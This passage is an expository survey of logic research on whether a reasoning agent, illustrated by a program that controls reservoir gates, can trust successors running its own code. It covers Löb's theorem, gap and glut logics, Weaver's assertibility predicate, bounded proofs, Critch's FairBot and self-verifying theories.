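Suppose the engineers offer the reservoir program a successor that runs the same code, program e. If the reservoir program is like Carlson's machine, it knows that whatever it knows is true. K can apply to a formula with a variable, so this includes "for every action b, if I know that b is safe, then b is safe". The program can read the successor's code but does not know that the code is its own, so it cannot infer that whatever the successor knows is also true.

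If the engineers add an axiom telling the reservoir program that program e lists everything it knows, Reinhardt's argument shows that its axioms become inconsistent. They could safely tell it that program e lists everything it knew *before* they added the axiom. The reservoir program could then conclude that whatever its successor knows is true, but it would know more than the successor, like a parent that reasons in T+1 and has a successor that reasons in T.

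A reservoir program like Alexander's machine has the opposite difficulty. It knows that the successor runs the same program, so it knows that the successor will open the gates only if "opening the gates is safe" is on their common list. But it cannot infer from this that opening them will be safe, unless it already knows that. The soundness schema would have allowed this inference. The engineers can make it because they can follow Alexander's proof that everything on the list is true.

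*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) extends both choices to families of theories. If we rank the theories so that no chain of them descends forever, each theory can state the code of every theory, including itself, and the truth of those ranked below it. Alternatively, each can state its own truth as well, but then it can give exact codes only for the theories below it and state merely that the rest have some code. Under either arrangement, a parent can know both the code and the truthfulness of a successor only if the successor ranks lower.

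Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, gives a reason for this descent. One agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other's knowledge is true. Programs can serve as codes for ordinals, and Alexander measures an agent's intelligence by the smallest ordinal above all those whose codes it recognises. If a parent totally endorses its successor, it can use the successor's code to write a program that lists every ordinal code the successor recognises. The parent knows these codes are all genuine, so it knows its new program is a code for a larger ordinal. By this measure, the parent is therefore more intelligent than its successor. Since no sequence of ordinals can decrease for ever, there can be no infinite line of agents in which each totally endorses the next.

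This argument assumes that the agents know a basic fact about codes for ordinals. *Self-referential theories* shows that if the theories have no vocabulary for ordinals, some rankings with an infinite descent are possible after all. The proof does not produce an example, so the engineers cannot use it to build one.

Alexander takes the 2019 result as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, but this goes further than the theorem. A parent could build a higher-ranking successor without *knowing* that all the successor's mathematical conclusions are true, and a successor with a better suggester might run a reservoir much better while recognising fewer ordinals. Alexander also describes how two designers could get round the result. Each writes part of the successor's code and keeps it secret from the other, so neither knows the whole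 program or totally endorses it, and each must trust code it has never read.

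## Would a non-classical logic let the agent trust itself?

The solutions so far keep classical logic and give up something else, such as known factivity, closure or a single level of knowledge. Jerzak argues that classical logic is at fault. On this view, an agent that reasons more cautiously about sentences like "the agent does not know this sentence" can have factivity, known factivity and closure together, even in a language with fixed-point sentences.

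### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Jerzak's theory is what logicians call a gap theory. It gives every sentence the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½ (neither). The negation of a sentence with value v has value 1 − v, so if a sentence has value ½, its negation does too. "A or B" takes the higher of the two values, and "A and B" the lower. An argument is valid if its conclusion has value 1 whenever all its premises do. Excluded middle, "A or not A", is not a law, because it has value ½ when A does.

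The truth predicate comes from Kripke, who built it in stages. At the start, we count no sentence as true. Next we count the sentences that have value 1 without relying on the truth predicate, such as "gate 3 is shut" if the gate is shut. Then we count "'gate 3 is shut' is true", and so on, until nothing new appears. We never count the liar sentence or its negation as true, so the liar sentence keeps the value ½. Jerzak then defines knowledge in terms of truth. An agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible world the agent cannot rule out.

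If A → B means "not A or B", then even A → A has value ½ when A does, and factivity fails for paradoxical sentences. Jerzak therefore uses a conditional from the philosopher Hartry Field and revises its value in stages. At each stage, A → B gets value 1 if A's value was no higher than B's at the previous stage. The agent cannot rule out the actual world, so K(⌜A⌝) never has a higher value than A, and K(⌜A⌝) → A always has value 1. This holds in every world, so the agent also knows it.

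Montague's derivation now fails at line 4. Its sentence D is equivalent to ¬K(⌜D⌝), and both D and K(⌜D⌝) have value ½. Line 3, K(⌜D⌝) → ¬K(⌜D⌝), therefore has value 1, but line 4, ¬K(⌜D⌝), has value ½. Classical logic allows the step from line 3 to line 4 because K(⌜D⌝) must be true or false, and line 3 rules out its being true. Kaplan and Montague's derivation fails at its own line 4 for the same reason.

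A gap theory has to drop excluded middle and also restrict reductio, the form of argument that rejects a supposition because it implies its own negation. Intuitionistic logic, which accepts "A or B" only when one of the two has a proof, lacks excluded middle but keeps reductio, so all seven lines of Montague's derivation are valid in it.

Jerzak finds the case for a non-classical logic strongest in ordinary language. Suppose the first starred sentence on a page is "You do not know the first starred sentence on the page you're reading." You can see the page, you understand the words, and you know that only truths can be known, so it is hard to say what knowledge you lack. On Jerzak's account, it is indeterminate whether you know the sentence.

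In arithmetic, it is harder to argue that understanding the word "knowledge" is enough to know each instance of factivity. An instance might read K(587) → ∃x(x = 0), and to know it, you must also have worked out that 587 is the code of "∃x(x = 0)". This objection is weaker for a program that routinely decodes such numbers.

### Accepting contradictions, or using a premise only once

A glut theory treats some sentences as both true and false. The standard example is Graham Priest's LP, the "logic of paradox". It uses the same three values and the same rules for "not", "and" and "or", but sentences with value ½ are acceptable as well as those with value 1. An argument is valid if acceptable premises always give an acceptable conclusion. "Gate 3 is shut and gate 3 is not shut" can have value ½ while "opening the gates is safe" has value 0, so a contradiction no longer implies everything.

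De Vos and colleagues treat this as a different kind of solution, in which the paradoxical conclusion still holds but is no longer unacceptable. They add that Haack's requirement that a theory be consistent would then become a requirement that it not prove every sentence.

Another option is to restrict how often an argument may use a premise. Contraction, the rule that takes us from A → (A → B) to A → B, lets an argument suppose A once and use it twice. If we read ¬K(⌜D⌝) as "K(⌜D⌝) implies a contradiction", line 3 of Montague's derivation becomes "K(⌜D⌝) implies that K(⌜D⌝) implies a contradiction", and line 4 follows from it only by contraction.

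| Approach | What it gives up | Effect on Montague's derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Excluded middle and unrestricted reductio | Line 4 does not follow from line 3. |
| Gluts | The rule that a contradiction implies everything | All seven lines can stand, but the contradiction in line 7 does not spread. |
| No contraction | Using one premise twice | Line 4 does not follow from line 3. |

The approaches overlap because of Curry's paradox. The argument about Santa Claus uses no negation, so tolerating contradictions does not block it. If a theory has the truth schema and a conditional that lets us infer B from A and A → B, contraction for that conditional makes every sentence provable. A glut theorist who wants such a conditional must therefore drop contraction, which Field's conditional also lacks. According to Jerzak, a Curry sentence with a false consequent alternates between 1 and 0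 from one stage to the next, so its final value is ½.

### Why Löb's proof survives

Löb's proof uses the premise □L twice at line 7, which a logic without contraction does not allow. Line 5 is □L → (□□L → □A), and line 6 is □L → □□L. To get line 7, □L → □A, we suppose □L, use it with line 6 to get □□L, and then use it again with line 5 to get □A.

But a non-classical logic of *knowledge* doesn't affect that step. □L means that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists, and it does not contain K. In Jerzak's theory, every sentence of pure arithmetic has value 1 or 0, and classical reasoning about such sentences, including contraction, remains valid. The consequence A might be a plain statement about gates, which also has value 1 or 0. Intuitionistic arithmetic doesn't help either, since the twelve lines use only rules for "if" that intuitionists accept.

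Jerzak's discussion of mathematical knowledge runs into the same limit as Gorbow's KT. Suppose an ideal agent can know exactly what some theory proves, and it knows that whatever it knows is true (factivity). Then it cannot also know that it knows whatever the theory proves, or the theory would prove its own consistency. The reservoir program would need that second piece of knowledge, because it learns from its successor's code only that the successor has a proof.

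In the models behind Jerzak's consistency proof, the agent knows every truth of arithmetic, which avoids the conflict. No program can list exactly those truths, so the models do not describe a program's knowledge.

### Four puzzles about acting on proofs

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver considers a machine that reasons in a theory S and may perform an action once it has proved a certain sentence A, which is said to license the action. He describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which the machine ought to be able to act but cannot.

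In the puzzle of *naturalistic trust*, the machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that S proves A, but without the soundness schema it can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

In *reflective trust*, the machine needs no assistant. It has a short proof that S proves A and an algorithm for writing out the proof of A, but the proof of A is astronomically long. The machine cannot rely on its own ability to prove A.

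We can easily deal with both cases by changing the program so that whenever A licenses an action, "S proves A" licenses it too. Weaver's other puzzles show that this change is not enough.

*Reflectively coherent trust* concerns a machine that has proved "for every n, S proves A(n)" but cannot go on to the general condition, "for every n, A(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory could always take this step. Weaver answers that no consistent theory of the usual kind can. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof in S of 0 = 0′". If n codes no such proof, S can verify this by calculation. If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)". Taking the step would then give S a proof of its own consistency. The easy change does not help, because the machine may be unable to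 show that S proves the general condition.

In *disjunctive trust*, the machine has proved "A, or S proves A" but hasn't proved either part on its own. If S is sound, A is true in both cases, but the machine can use neither A nor "S proves A" as a license.

Weaver shows that the machine cannot safely delete every mention of provability before deciding what a sentence licenses. PA proves Gödel's second theorem for PA, "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves 0 = 0′". The deletions turn this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 0′", which implies that PA is inconsistent.

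### A predicate for what one may assert

Weaver's solution uses assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics, that means a proof in the informal sense, an argument that really establishes its conclusion, rather than a derivation in a particular formal system. Let J(⌜A⌝) mean that A is assertible. Weaver gives six axioms for J, which also apply to sentences that contain J.

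| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| J(⌜A ∨ B⌝) ↔ J(⌜A⌝) ∨ J(⌜B⌝) | "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is or B is. |
| J(⌜A ∧ B⌝) ↔ J(⌜A⌝) ∧ J(⌜B⌝) | "A and B" is assertible exactly when both are. |
| If J(⌜A(n)⌝) for some n, then J(⌜for some n, A(n)⌝) | An assertible example makes the existence claim assertible. |
| J(⌜for every n, A(n)⌝) ↔ for every n, J(⌜A(n)⌝) | A general claim is assertible exactly when all its instances are. |
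| J(⌜A → B⌝) → (J(⌜A⌝) → J(⌜B⌝)) | Closure, in its conditional form. |
| A → J(⌜A⌝) | Capture: if A, then A is assertible. |

Capture would be absurd for knowledge, but Weaver defends it for assertibility by using intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain J. An intuitionist reads "if A, then B" as a method for turning a proof of A into a proof of B. If every proof must be recognisable as a proof, a proof of A can easily be turned into a proof that A is assertible.

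Weaver's axioms omit factivity, J(⌜A⌝) → A. Weaver argues that adopting it would mean endorsing all proofs at once, including proofs that use factivity, which would be circular. Löb's theorem also rules it out as a general axiom. Capture supplies both necessitation and KK introspection for J, and together with closure these are the conditions for the theorem. A consistent theory with Weaver's axioms can therefore prove J(⌜A⌝) → A only when it already proves A.

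Let Q be a sentence equivalent to ¬J(⌜Q⌝), "this sentence is not assertible". Suppose Q. Then Q is not assertible, but by capture it is. This contradiction proves ¬Q, so by capture ¬Q is assertible.

With factivity, J(⌜Q⌝) would imply Q, which we have just refuted, so Q would not be assertible. But that is what Q means, so Q would be true after all. Without factivity, we can show only that *if* Q is assertible, so is 0 = 0′, because Q and ¬Q would then both be assertible. We don't have to say whether Q is assertible.

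With excluded middle, we would have to accept that 0 = 0′ is assertible. If Q is assertible, then so is 0 = 0′. If Q is not assertible, then Q is true, which contradicts ¬Q, and everything follows from a contradiction.

### A theory that asserts its own soundness

Let S be a theory that extends PA, and let SJ be the theory we get by adding J, the six axioms, and induction for formulas that contain J. Weaver then adds one more axiom, the jump axiom, which states that every other axiom of SJ is assertible. With it, SJ proves

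for every sentence A, □SJ(⌜A⌝) → J(⌜A⌝).

The proof shows by induction that every line of a derivation, including the last, is assertible. By the jump axiom, all the other axioms are assertible, and by capture the jump axiom is too. Each later line follows from earlier ones by modus ponens, the inference from A and A → B to B, possibly under "for every n". If the earlier lines are assertible, the new line is too, by closure and the axiom for general claims.

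SJ therefore proves a single general statement about all its own theorems, which looks much like the soundness schema. Löb's theorem does not rule it out, because the statement ends in "A is assertible" where the schema has "A". SJ also proves J(⌜SJ is consistent⌝). It proves that, for every n, SJ proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 0′". Each of these instances is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for general claims, so is their generalisation.

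To make this useful, Weaver adds a rule for action, called the box rule. If A licenses an action, so does "A is assertible". When the assistant reports a proof of A in SJ, the machine infers J(⌜A⌝) and acts, which resolves the puzzle of naturalistic trust. The same inference settles reflective trust. In the general case, "for every n, SJ proves A(n)" implies that every A(n) is assertible, and hence that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible too. In disjunctive trust, A implies J(⌜A⌝) by capture and "SJ proves A" implies it as well, so the machine can infer J(⌜A⌝) in both cases.

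The box rule does not allow the disastrous deletions. SJ lets us replace "provable" with "assertible" only in one direction, and we cannot infer J(⌜A → B⌝) from J(⌜A⌝) → J(⌜B⌝).

### What the box rule takes on trust

An agent that follows the box rule acts on sentences it cannot prove. In SJ, "opening the gates is assertibly safe" does not imply that opening them is safe. Weaver therefore proves a separate safety result. If S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then SJ does not prove A, or that A is assertible, or that it is assertible that A is assertible, and so on for any finite number of steps.

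The result depends on S being sound. Weaver shows that consistency is not enough, using as S the theory PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory proves that PA proves 0 = 0′, and therefore that SJ proves it too. By the theorem about SJ's own proofs, SJ then proves that 0 = 0′ is assertible.

For a reservoir program, this is much worse than the false axiom alone. "If 0 = 0′, then opening the gates is safe" is a theorem, so by closure it is assertible that opening the gates is safe. The same holds for every other action, and the box rule permits them all. The program cannot detect this problem from the inside, because SJ is still consistent.

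So the engineers must judge that S is sound and write the box rule into the program, which is reasonable to ask of them if S is PA. The program can then act on proofs it has not seen, and its own language can express why this is legitimate, in terms of assertibility.

### Successors that act for themselves

Weaver acknowledges that a successor raises a harder problem than an assistant, because the parent must endorse the successor's decisions in advance. Weaver cautiously suggests letting the second machine think but not act.

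For successors that do act, Weaver weakens the condition for acting. Let G be the statement that the goal is achieved, and write Jⁿ(G) for "it is assertible that it is assertible that … G", with n repetitions. The parent may take an action if it can prove that the action leads to J^κ₁(G). Its successor needs J^κ₂(G), the next machine needs J^κ₃(G), and so on, where

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end.

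The parent can then approve its successor. It knows from the successor's code that the successor takes an action b only if there is a proof of b → J^κ₂(G), so by the theorem about proofs, b → J^κ₂(G) is assertible. Weaver assumes that the parent can also prove that the successor will take some action. Once the successor takes b, b is assertible by capture, so J^κ₂(G) is assertible by closure. This adds one more J and gives J^κ₁(G), which is what the parent needs.

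If κ₁ were 10, this would be another countdown like the one from T+10. Weaver leaves the numbers unspecified, so no machine is at a definite distance from the end. No ordinary numbers can satisfy all the equations, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every ordinary number. But any proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and ordinary numbers can satisfy those, so adding the equations to a consistent theory does not make it inconsistent. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard", compares it in this respect with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

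The construction has a more serious defect than its odd interpretation. Weaver assumes, but does not prove, that the theorem about proofs and the safety result both carry over to the theory with the new equations, and they cannot both do so. For every n, the theory proves κ₁ ≥ n by combining n equations, and it can prove that it does. The theorem about proofs then makes κ₁ ≥ n assertible for every n. The axiom for general claims makes it assertible that κ₁ is at least as large as every number, including κ₁ + 1. It follows that 0 = 0′ is assertible, so the safety result fails.

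From there, the theory proves J^κ₁(G) whatever the parent does, so every machine in the line may take any action. The equations make the theory ω-inconsistent, the defect that McGee found in theories of truth, and the axiom for general claims then makes a contradiction assertible. Dropping that axiom would reopen the puzzle of reflectively coherent trust and remove a step from the proof that every theorem is assertible. Weaver's solution therefore works for assistants but not for an endless line of independent successors.

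### Changing the logic of arithmetic

Weaver keeps classical logic for sentences of pure arithmetic. Blocking Löb's proof itself requires changing the logic there. *Have a thing?* (Bobrow, Ford and Milenkovic, 2025) develops grounded arithmetic, a gap theory in which a sentence is like a computation that may return "true", return "false" or run for ever. "This sentence is false" is a program that keeps calling itself and never returns.

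The main restriction in grounded arithmetic is that we must prove a sentence has a truth value before supposing it, whether to refute it or to prove a conditional that starts with it (Ford, 2026, *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic*). The diagonal lemma needs a similar precondition. As a result, the usual proof of Gödel's second theorem fails, and Ford leaves it open whether grounded arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

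Two later systems give some idea of what an agent could do with such a theory. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs that a version with quantifiers is sound and consistent. But in this version, a general claim can lack a truth value even when every instance of it is provable. This is awkward for a parent whose knowledge of its successor consists of claims that begin "for every action".

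The same version cannot certify that its own unbounded searches have definite answers, as Ford (2026) notes in *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic*. "There is a proof that opening the gates is safe" describes such a search, which may never end. The agent therefore cannot simply suppose that there is a proof and derive a conditional from it, as the soundness schema requires. Ford adds a rule that certifies many more questions as having answers, but the resulting system still can neither prove nor refute its Gödel sentence.

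Another approach is to base arithmetic on a relevant logic, which accepts a conditional only if its first half bears on its second. A contradiction about one subject therefore does not imply everything about another. The logician Robert Meyer built the theory R♯ by adding Peano's axioms to a relevant logic called R. Meyer and Mortensen, in *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics*, recall that R♯ has an elementary proof of absolute consistency, meaning that R♯ does not prove every sentence. The proof uses arithmetic modulo 2, in which only the difference between odd and even matters. All the theorems of R♯ are acceptable in this model, but 0 = 0′ (that is, 0 = 1) is not.

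This is useful in the register example. An R♯ successor would write 3 and 5 only if it had a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. But 15 is odd and 12 is even, so the model rules out such a proof. A modulo-3 model rules out 3 × 5 = 13, and other false equations need other moduli. A parent that reasons in PA can carry out this simple argument, so it could approve an R♯ successor for this task.

The parent would still be handing over to a successor with a weaker logic. R allows contraction, so line 7 of Löb's proof is still valid, and the model does not show that a parent reasoning in R♯ could approve a successor that also reasons in R♯. Absolute consistency also does not exclude every contradiction. Each true equation also counts as false in the model, so it cannot show that R♯ never proves both a sentence and its negation.

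### Can a successor that tolerates contradictions act safely?

*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)*, posted in 2015, applies a glut theory to successors. Its theory, PA⋆, combines arithmetic with the logic LP. According to the draft's author, PA⋆ proves its own soundness schema without proving every sentence. If so, a parent can prove that whatever a successor with the same theory proves is acceptable, and Löb's theorem must fail for PA⋆. When a reader asked which step in the theorem's proof fails, the author could offer only conjectures.

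One rule a non-classical logic could give up to block Löb's proof is modus ponens, which the proof needs at lines 10 and 12. In LP, A → B means "not A or B", so if A has value ½ and B has value 0, A → B has value ½. A and A → B are then both acceptable, but B is not. However, the reservoir program also needs modus ponens. Without it, the program cannot use "If the successor proves that opening the gates is safe, then opening them is safe" to conclude from the successor's proof that opening them is safe. PA⋆ would therefore need a stronger conditional that does not obey contraction.

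Another reader asked whether a proof in PA⋆ that an action achieves the goal ever guarantees that the action does achieve it. The discussion leaves this open, and there is reason to doubt it. *Paraconsistent Logic for Dialethic Arithmetics* (Tedder 2014) studies arithmetics in LP with "collapse" models, which treat some different numbers as the same. Every truth of ordinary arithmetic holds in such a model, but so do some false equations. If 3 × 5 = 12 were a theorem, the successor could write 3 and 5 into the registers and lose 1000, even though it could also prove that 3 × 5 = 15.

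The draft's agents can also have proofs that an action b achieves the goal G and that it does not. An agent that acts on any proof of b → G would then go ahead. A reader suggested a stricter condition, that the agent must prove

(b → G) ∧ ¬(b → ¬G).

The reader doubted that the condition would work, because "consistently" is hard to express in a logic that tolerates contradictions. The author thought it might work, and that agents using such a logic should have to meet it. In LP, requiring both b → G and ¬(b → ¬G) doesn't exclude the dangerous case, in which b → ¬G is also acceptable. Suppose the agent takes action b, so b has value 1, and G has value ½. Then b → G, b → ¬G and ¬(b → ¬G) all have value ½, which LP accepts, so the agent can meet the condition while also accepting b → ¬G.

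The engineers could put the restriction in the checker instead, and let the successor act only if no proof exists that the action fails. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid in a finite number of steps, but no finite search through longer and longer proofs can show that none exists. A search with a time limit would catch contradictions with short proofs and miss the others.

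## How much of its own reasoning can a classical agent vouch for?

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable. It can still prove this about some of them, such as those that use only certain axioms or stay below a certain length. A parent that reasons in ordinary arithmetic with classical logic can therefore approve a successor designed to use only such proofs.

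### Proofs from finitely many axioms

PA has infinitely many axioms, because induction supplies one for each property that arithmetic can express. PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, which are theories that use only finitely many of these axioms. *Incompleteness of boundedly axiomatizable theories* traces the proof method, which relies on partial definitions of truth, to the logician Andrzej Mostowski.

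The obvious argument for the consistency of PA is that its axioms are true, its rules lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 0′ is not true. PA cannot carry out this argument, because by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences. But PA can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. If a sentence has no quantifiers ("for every" and "for some"), as with 2 × 6 = 12, a calculation settles whether it is true. "For some x, A(x)" is true if A(k) is true for some number k, so the definition for sentences with one quantifier can build on the definition for sentences with none. Continuing in this way gives longer and longer formulas Tr₁, Tr₂, Tr₃ and so on, where Trₙ defines truth for sentences with at most n quantifiers.

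Now take a finite fragment F, and choose n large enough for all its axioms. A proof from F may make a detour through more complex formulas, but PA proves that we can always rewrite it without such detours. PA then proves, by induction on the number of lines, that every line of the rewritten proof is true according to Trₙ. Since 0 = 0′ is not, F is consistent. The same method proves, for any formula A(x), that

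for every number b, if F proves A(b), then A(b).

This is the step the parent was missing, for a successor that reasons in F instead of PA. In the register example, a parent that reasons in PA could build a successor that reasons in Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms. Robinson arithmetic proves every true equation between particular numbers, so the successor can still find 2 and 6. The parent can prove that the successor will never write 3 and 5, and it approves all the successor's actions without predicting any of them.

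The method also works for stronger theories. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), every consistent theory that adds axioms to PA in the same language proves that each of its finite fragments is consistent.

However, PA needs a separate proof for each fragment. It does not prove the general statement that all its finite fragments are consistent. Any contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so the general statement would imply that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove. The parent therefore has to choose a particular fragment for its successor, as a parent that reasons in T+ω does, and the line of successors again ends.

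### A rule that the agent cannot prove safe

If PA is sound, an agent that reasons in PA can safely follow the rule of concluding A whenever it has proved □A, but it cannot prove that the rule is always safe. The rule is safe for a sentence A if

□□A → □A,

which means that if PA proves that A is provable, then A is provable. This is the instance of the soundness schema for the sentence □A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it only if PA proves □A. When A is 0 = 0′, □A says that PA is inconsistent, which PA does not prove if it is sound. PA therefore cannot prove that the rule is safe in this case.

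If the false axiom that PA is inconsistent were added to PA, the rule would yield 0 = 0′. An agent that uses the rule therefore depends on the engineers' judgment that its theory is sound, and it cannot pass that judgment on to a successor as a theorem.

PA can, however, vouch for any particular proof. For each number n and each sentence A, PA proves

if n codes a proof of A, then A.

For any particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n codes a proof of A, then PA proves A, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, PA can verify this by calculation, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. Gödel noticed that the soundness schema is different, as Gadsby recounts in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025). The schema begins "if *some* number codes a proof of A", and no calculation can check every number. A parent can therefore certify an action once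 it has the successor's proof of that action, but in this arrangement the successor only gives advice.

### Proofs up to a set length

A real machine can only store proofs up to some length. Suppose the successor may use all of PA, but its checker rejects any proof with more than n symbols. The parent then needs to rule out only short contradictions. Let Con(n) be the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 0′ with at most n symbols". PA proves Con(n) for every particular n, since there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. But the parent also has to find and store the proof of Con(n), so the length of that proof matters.

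For n = 1,000,000, roughly the number of characters in a long novel, an alphabet of 20 symbols gives about 10^1,301,030 strings, so the parent cannot check them one by one. Pavel Pudlák proved in 1986 that PA has far shorter proofs of Con(n), with length at most polynomial in n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) explains that these proofs also rely on partial truth definitions. A proof with at most a million symbols cannot contain a formula with more than a million quantifiers, so a single truth definition covers every line of every such proof. If the polynomial were n², the proof of Con(1,000,000) would have 10^12 symbols, which would fit on a one-terabyte disk.

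Harvey Friedman had already shown in 1979 that, for some fixed ε > 0, every proof of Con(n) in PA has at least n^ε symbols. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's. If PA is consistent, the sentence "this sentence has no proof with at most n symbols" must be true, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. That sentence follows from Con(n) by a short argument, so a proof of Con(n) cannot be very short either.

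Pudlák later raised the lower bound to about n/(log n)², for proofs that may introduce a name for an object once they have shown it exists. For n = 1,000,000, this is about 2,500 symbols, up to a constant factor. In *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, Urquhart (2018) cites the bound when discussing whether PA has a contradiction shorter than 2^1000 symbols. For n = 2^1000, the lower bound is about 10^295 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

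An agent with a rule for inferring A from □A could still conclude Con(2^1000). Pudlák's handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs* shows that PA has a short proof that Con(2^1000) is *provable*. For Con(2^m), the length of this proof grows only with the logarithm of m. The rule adds no theorems if PA is sound, but it can save more proof steps than any computer could carry out.

The truth definition also shows that whatever PA proves in at most n symbols is true. A parent that reasons in PA can therefore approve every action its successor bases on such proofs, and the successor keeps all of PA's axioms. But the proof that justifies this approval must fit within the parent's own limit. If it took n² symbols, a parent with a limit of 10^12 symbols could approve a successor with a limit of a million, which could approve one with a limit of 1,000, which could approve one with a limit of about 30.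 The limits might fall more slowly, because Pudlák reduced the length of the consistency proof to a constant multiple of n for many theories with finitely many axioms. The lower bound of n/(log n)² is less than n, so it does not by itself rule out a successor with the same limit as its parent.

A parent might even approve a successor with a slightly stronger theory, if it only rules out contradictions with proofs up to a set length. Pudlák conjectures that PA has no polynomial-length proofs that PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" yields no contradiction in a proof of length up to n. A proof of this conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP. But Freund and Pakhomov's *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA does have such proofs for a weaker extension. Its extra axiom says that the x-th in a series of ever stronger fragments of PA is consistent whenever a certain extremely fast-growing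 function has a value at x. PA does not prove this axiom, or that the function always has a value.

### Can one proof cover every limit?

With these methods, the parent needs a new and usually longer proof each time the limit goes up. It would be more convenient to prove once and for all that bounded proofs are reliable, whatever the limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows why this does not work. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs that grows sufficiently fast with k. Suppose T proves

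for every k, if p(k) has a proof with at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then for some number k̂, T also proves

for every k > k̂, p(k).

For example, let p(k) be "closing the gates is safe when the water is k millimetres deep", and let the limit on proof length be k symbols. If T proved that its proofs of p(k) within this limit were always reliable, it would prove that closing the gates is safe at every depth above k̂, without any information about the dam.

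Critch obtains the theorem by going through Löb's proof and counting symbols. The steps are the same for every k, and only the numeral for k changes. In binary, that numeral has about log k digits, so the proofs in the argument also grow slowly. Verifying that a given proof exists takes extra symbols. Critch expects their number to be at most proportional to the length of the proof in practical systems, in which case any limit that grows faster than log k is eventually large enough. The theorem is compatible with Pudlák's result, because PA can still prove that its proofs are reliable up to each particular limit. Critch's theorem excludes only a single proof for all limits, so Löb's theorem still applies to an agent with limited memory.

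The theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Critch's program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof with at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate with it. By the theorem, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough, because their code guarantees the theorem's premise: if there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and none answered correctly at first, since it might seem that each copy would wait for the other and both would defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have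 since formalised games between such programs in the proof checker Lean.

FairBot can rely on the premise because finding the proof causes it to cooperate, but finding a proof that closing the gates is safe does not make closing them safe. A program can therefore use the bounded theorem to show that it and its equal will cooperate, but not that its equal's judgments about the dam are correct.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

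Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories with slightly too little. Each has an axiom that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would create a contradiction, but Willard's theories remain consistent.

They avoid the contradiction because they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, although they can verify particular cases such as 3 × 5 = 15. Gödel's argument has to code long expressions as very large numbers, and multiplication produces such numbers quickly. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024, which has more than 300 digits, whereas doubling it ten times gives only 2048. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard recalls that two of these consistency proofs fail if we also assume that products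 always exist.

These two consistency proofs also cover only semantic tableaux, a method of proof that breaks sentences into their parts and does not use modus ponens. Anything provable with modus ponens also has a tableau proof, but that proof may be enormously longer. A theory without multiplication cannot prove that numbers large enough to code it exist. The theory can therefore rule out a contradiction among tableau proofs without ruling one out for a successor that uses modus ponens.

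If a parent and its successor both use such a theory and limit themselves to tableau proofs, the parent can prove that none of the successor's proofs will end in a contradiction. The successor doesn't need a weaker theory or a limit on the length of its proofs. Consistency might be enough for the register task, where the parent can refute every wrong answer, but it is not enough for the reservoir, where a consistent successor may still be wrong about the gates. The loss of multiplication is also awkward, because the expected utility of installing a successor is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities. Willard notes that the situation is subtler for floating-point multiplication, the approximate kind that computers use.

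### Consistency as a list of sentences

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency, and that Gödel's theorem seems to rule this out only because logicians express consistency in the wrong way, as the single sentence "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 0′". PA's axioms also hold in non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers. In some of these models, an extra element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 0′", although it does not code any finite proof. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) therefore replaces the single sentence with a list: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 0′", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 0′", and so on.

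PA proves each sentence on the list by calculation, but Artemov requires a uniform method, called a selector proof. It consists of a computable function s and a proof in PA that

for every x, s(x) codes a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 0′".

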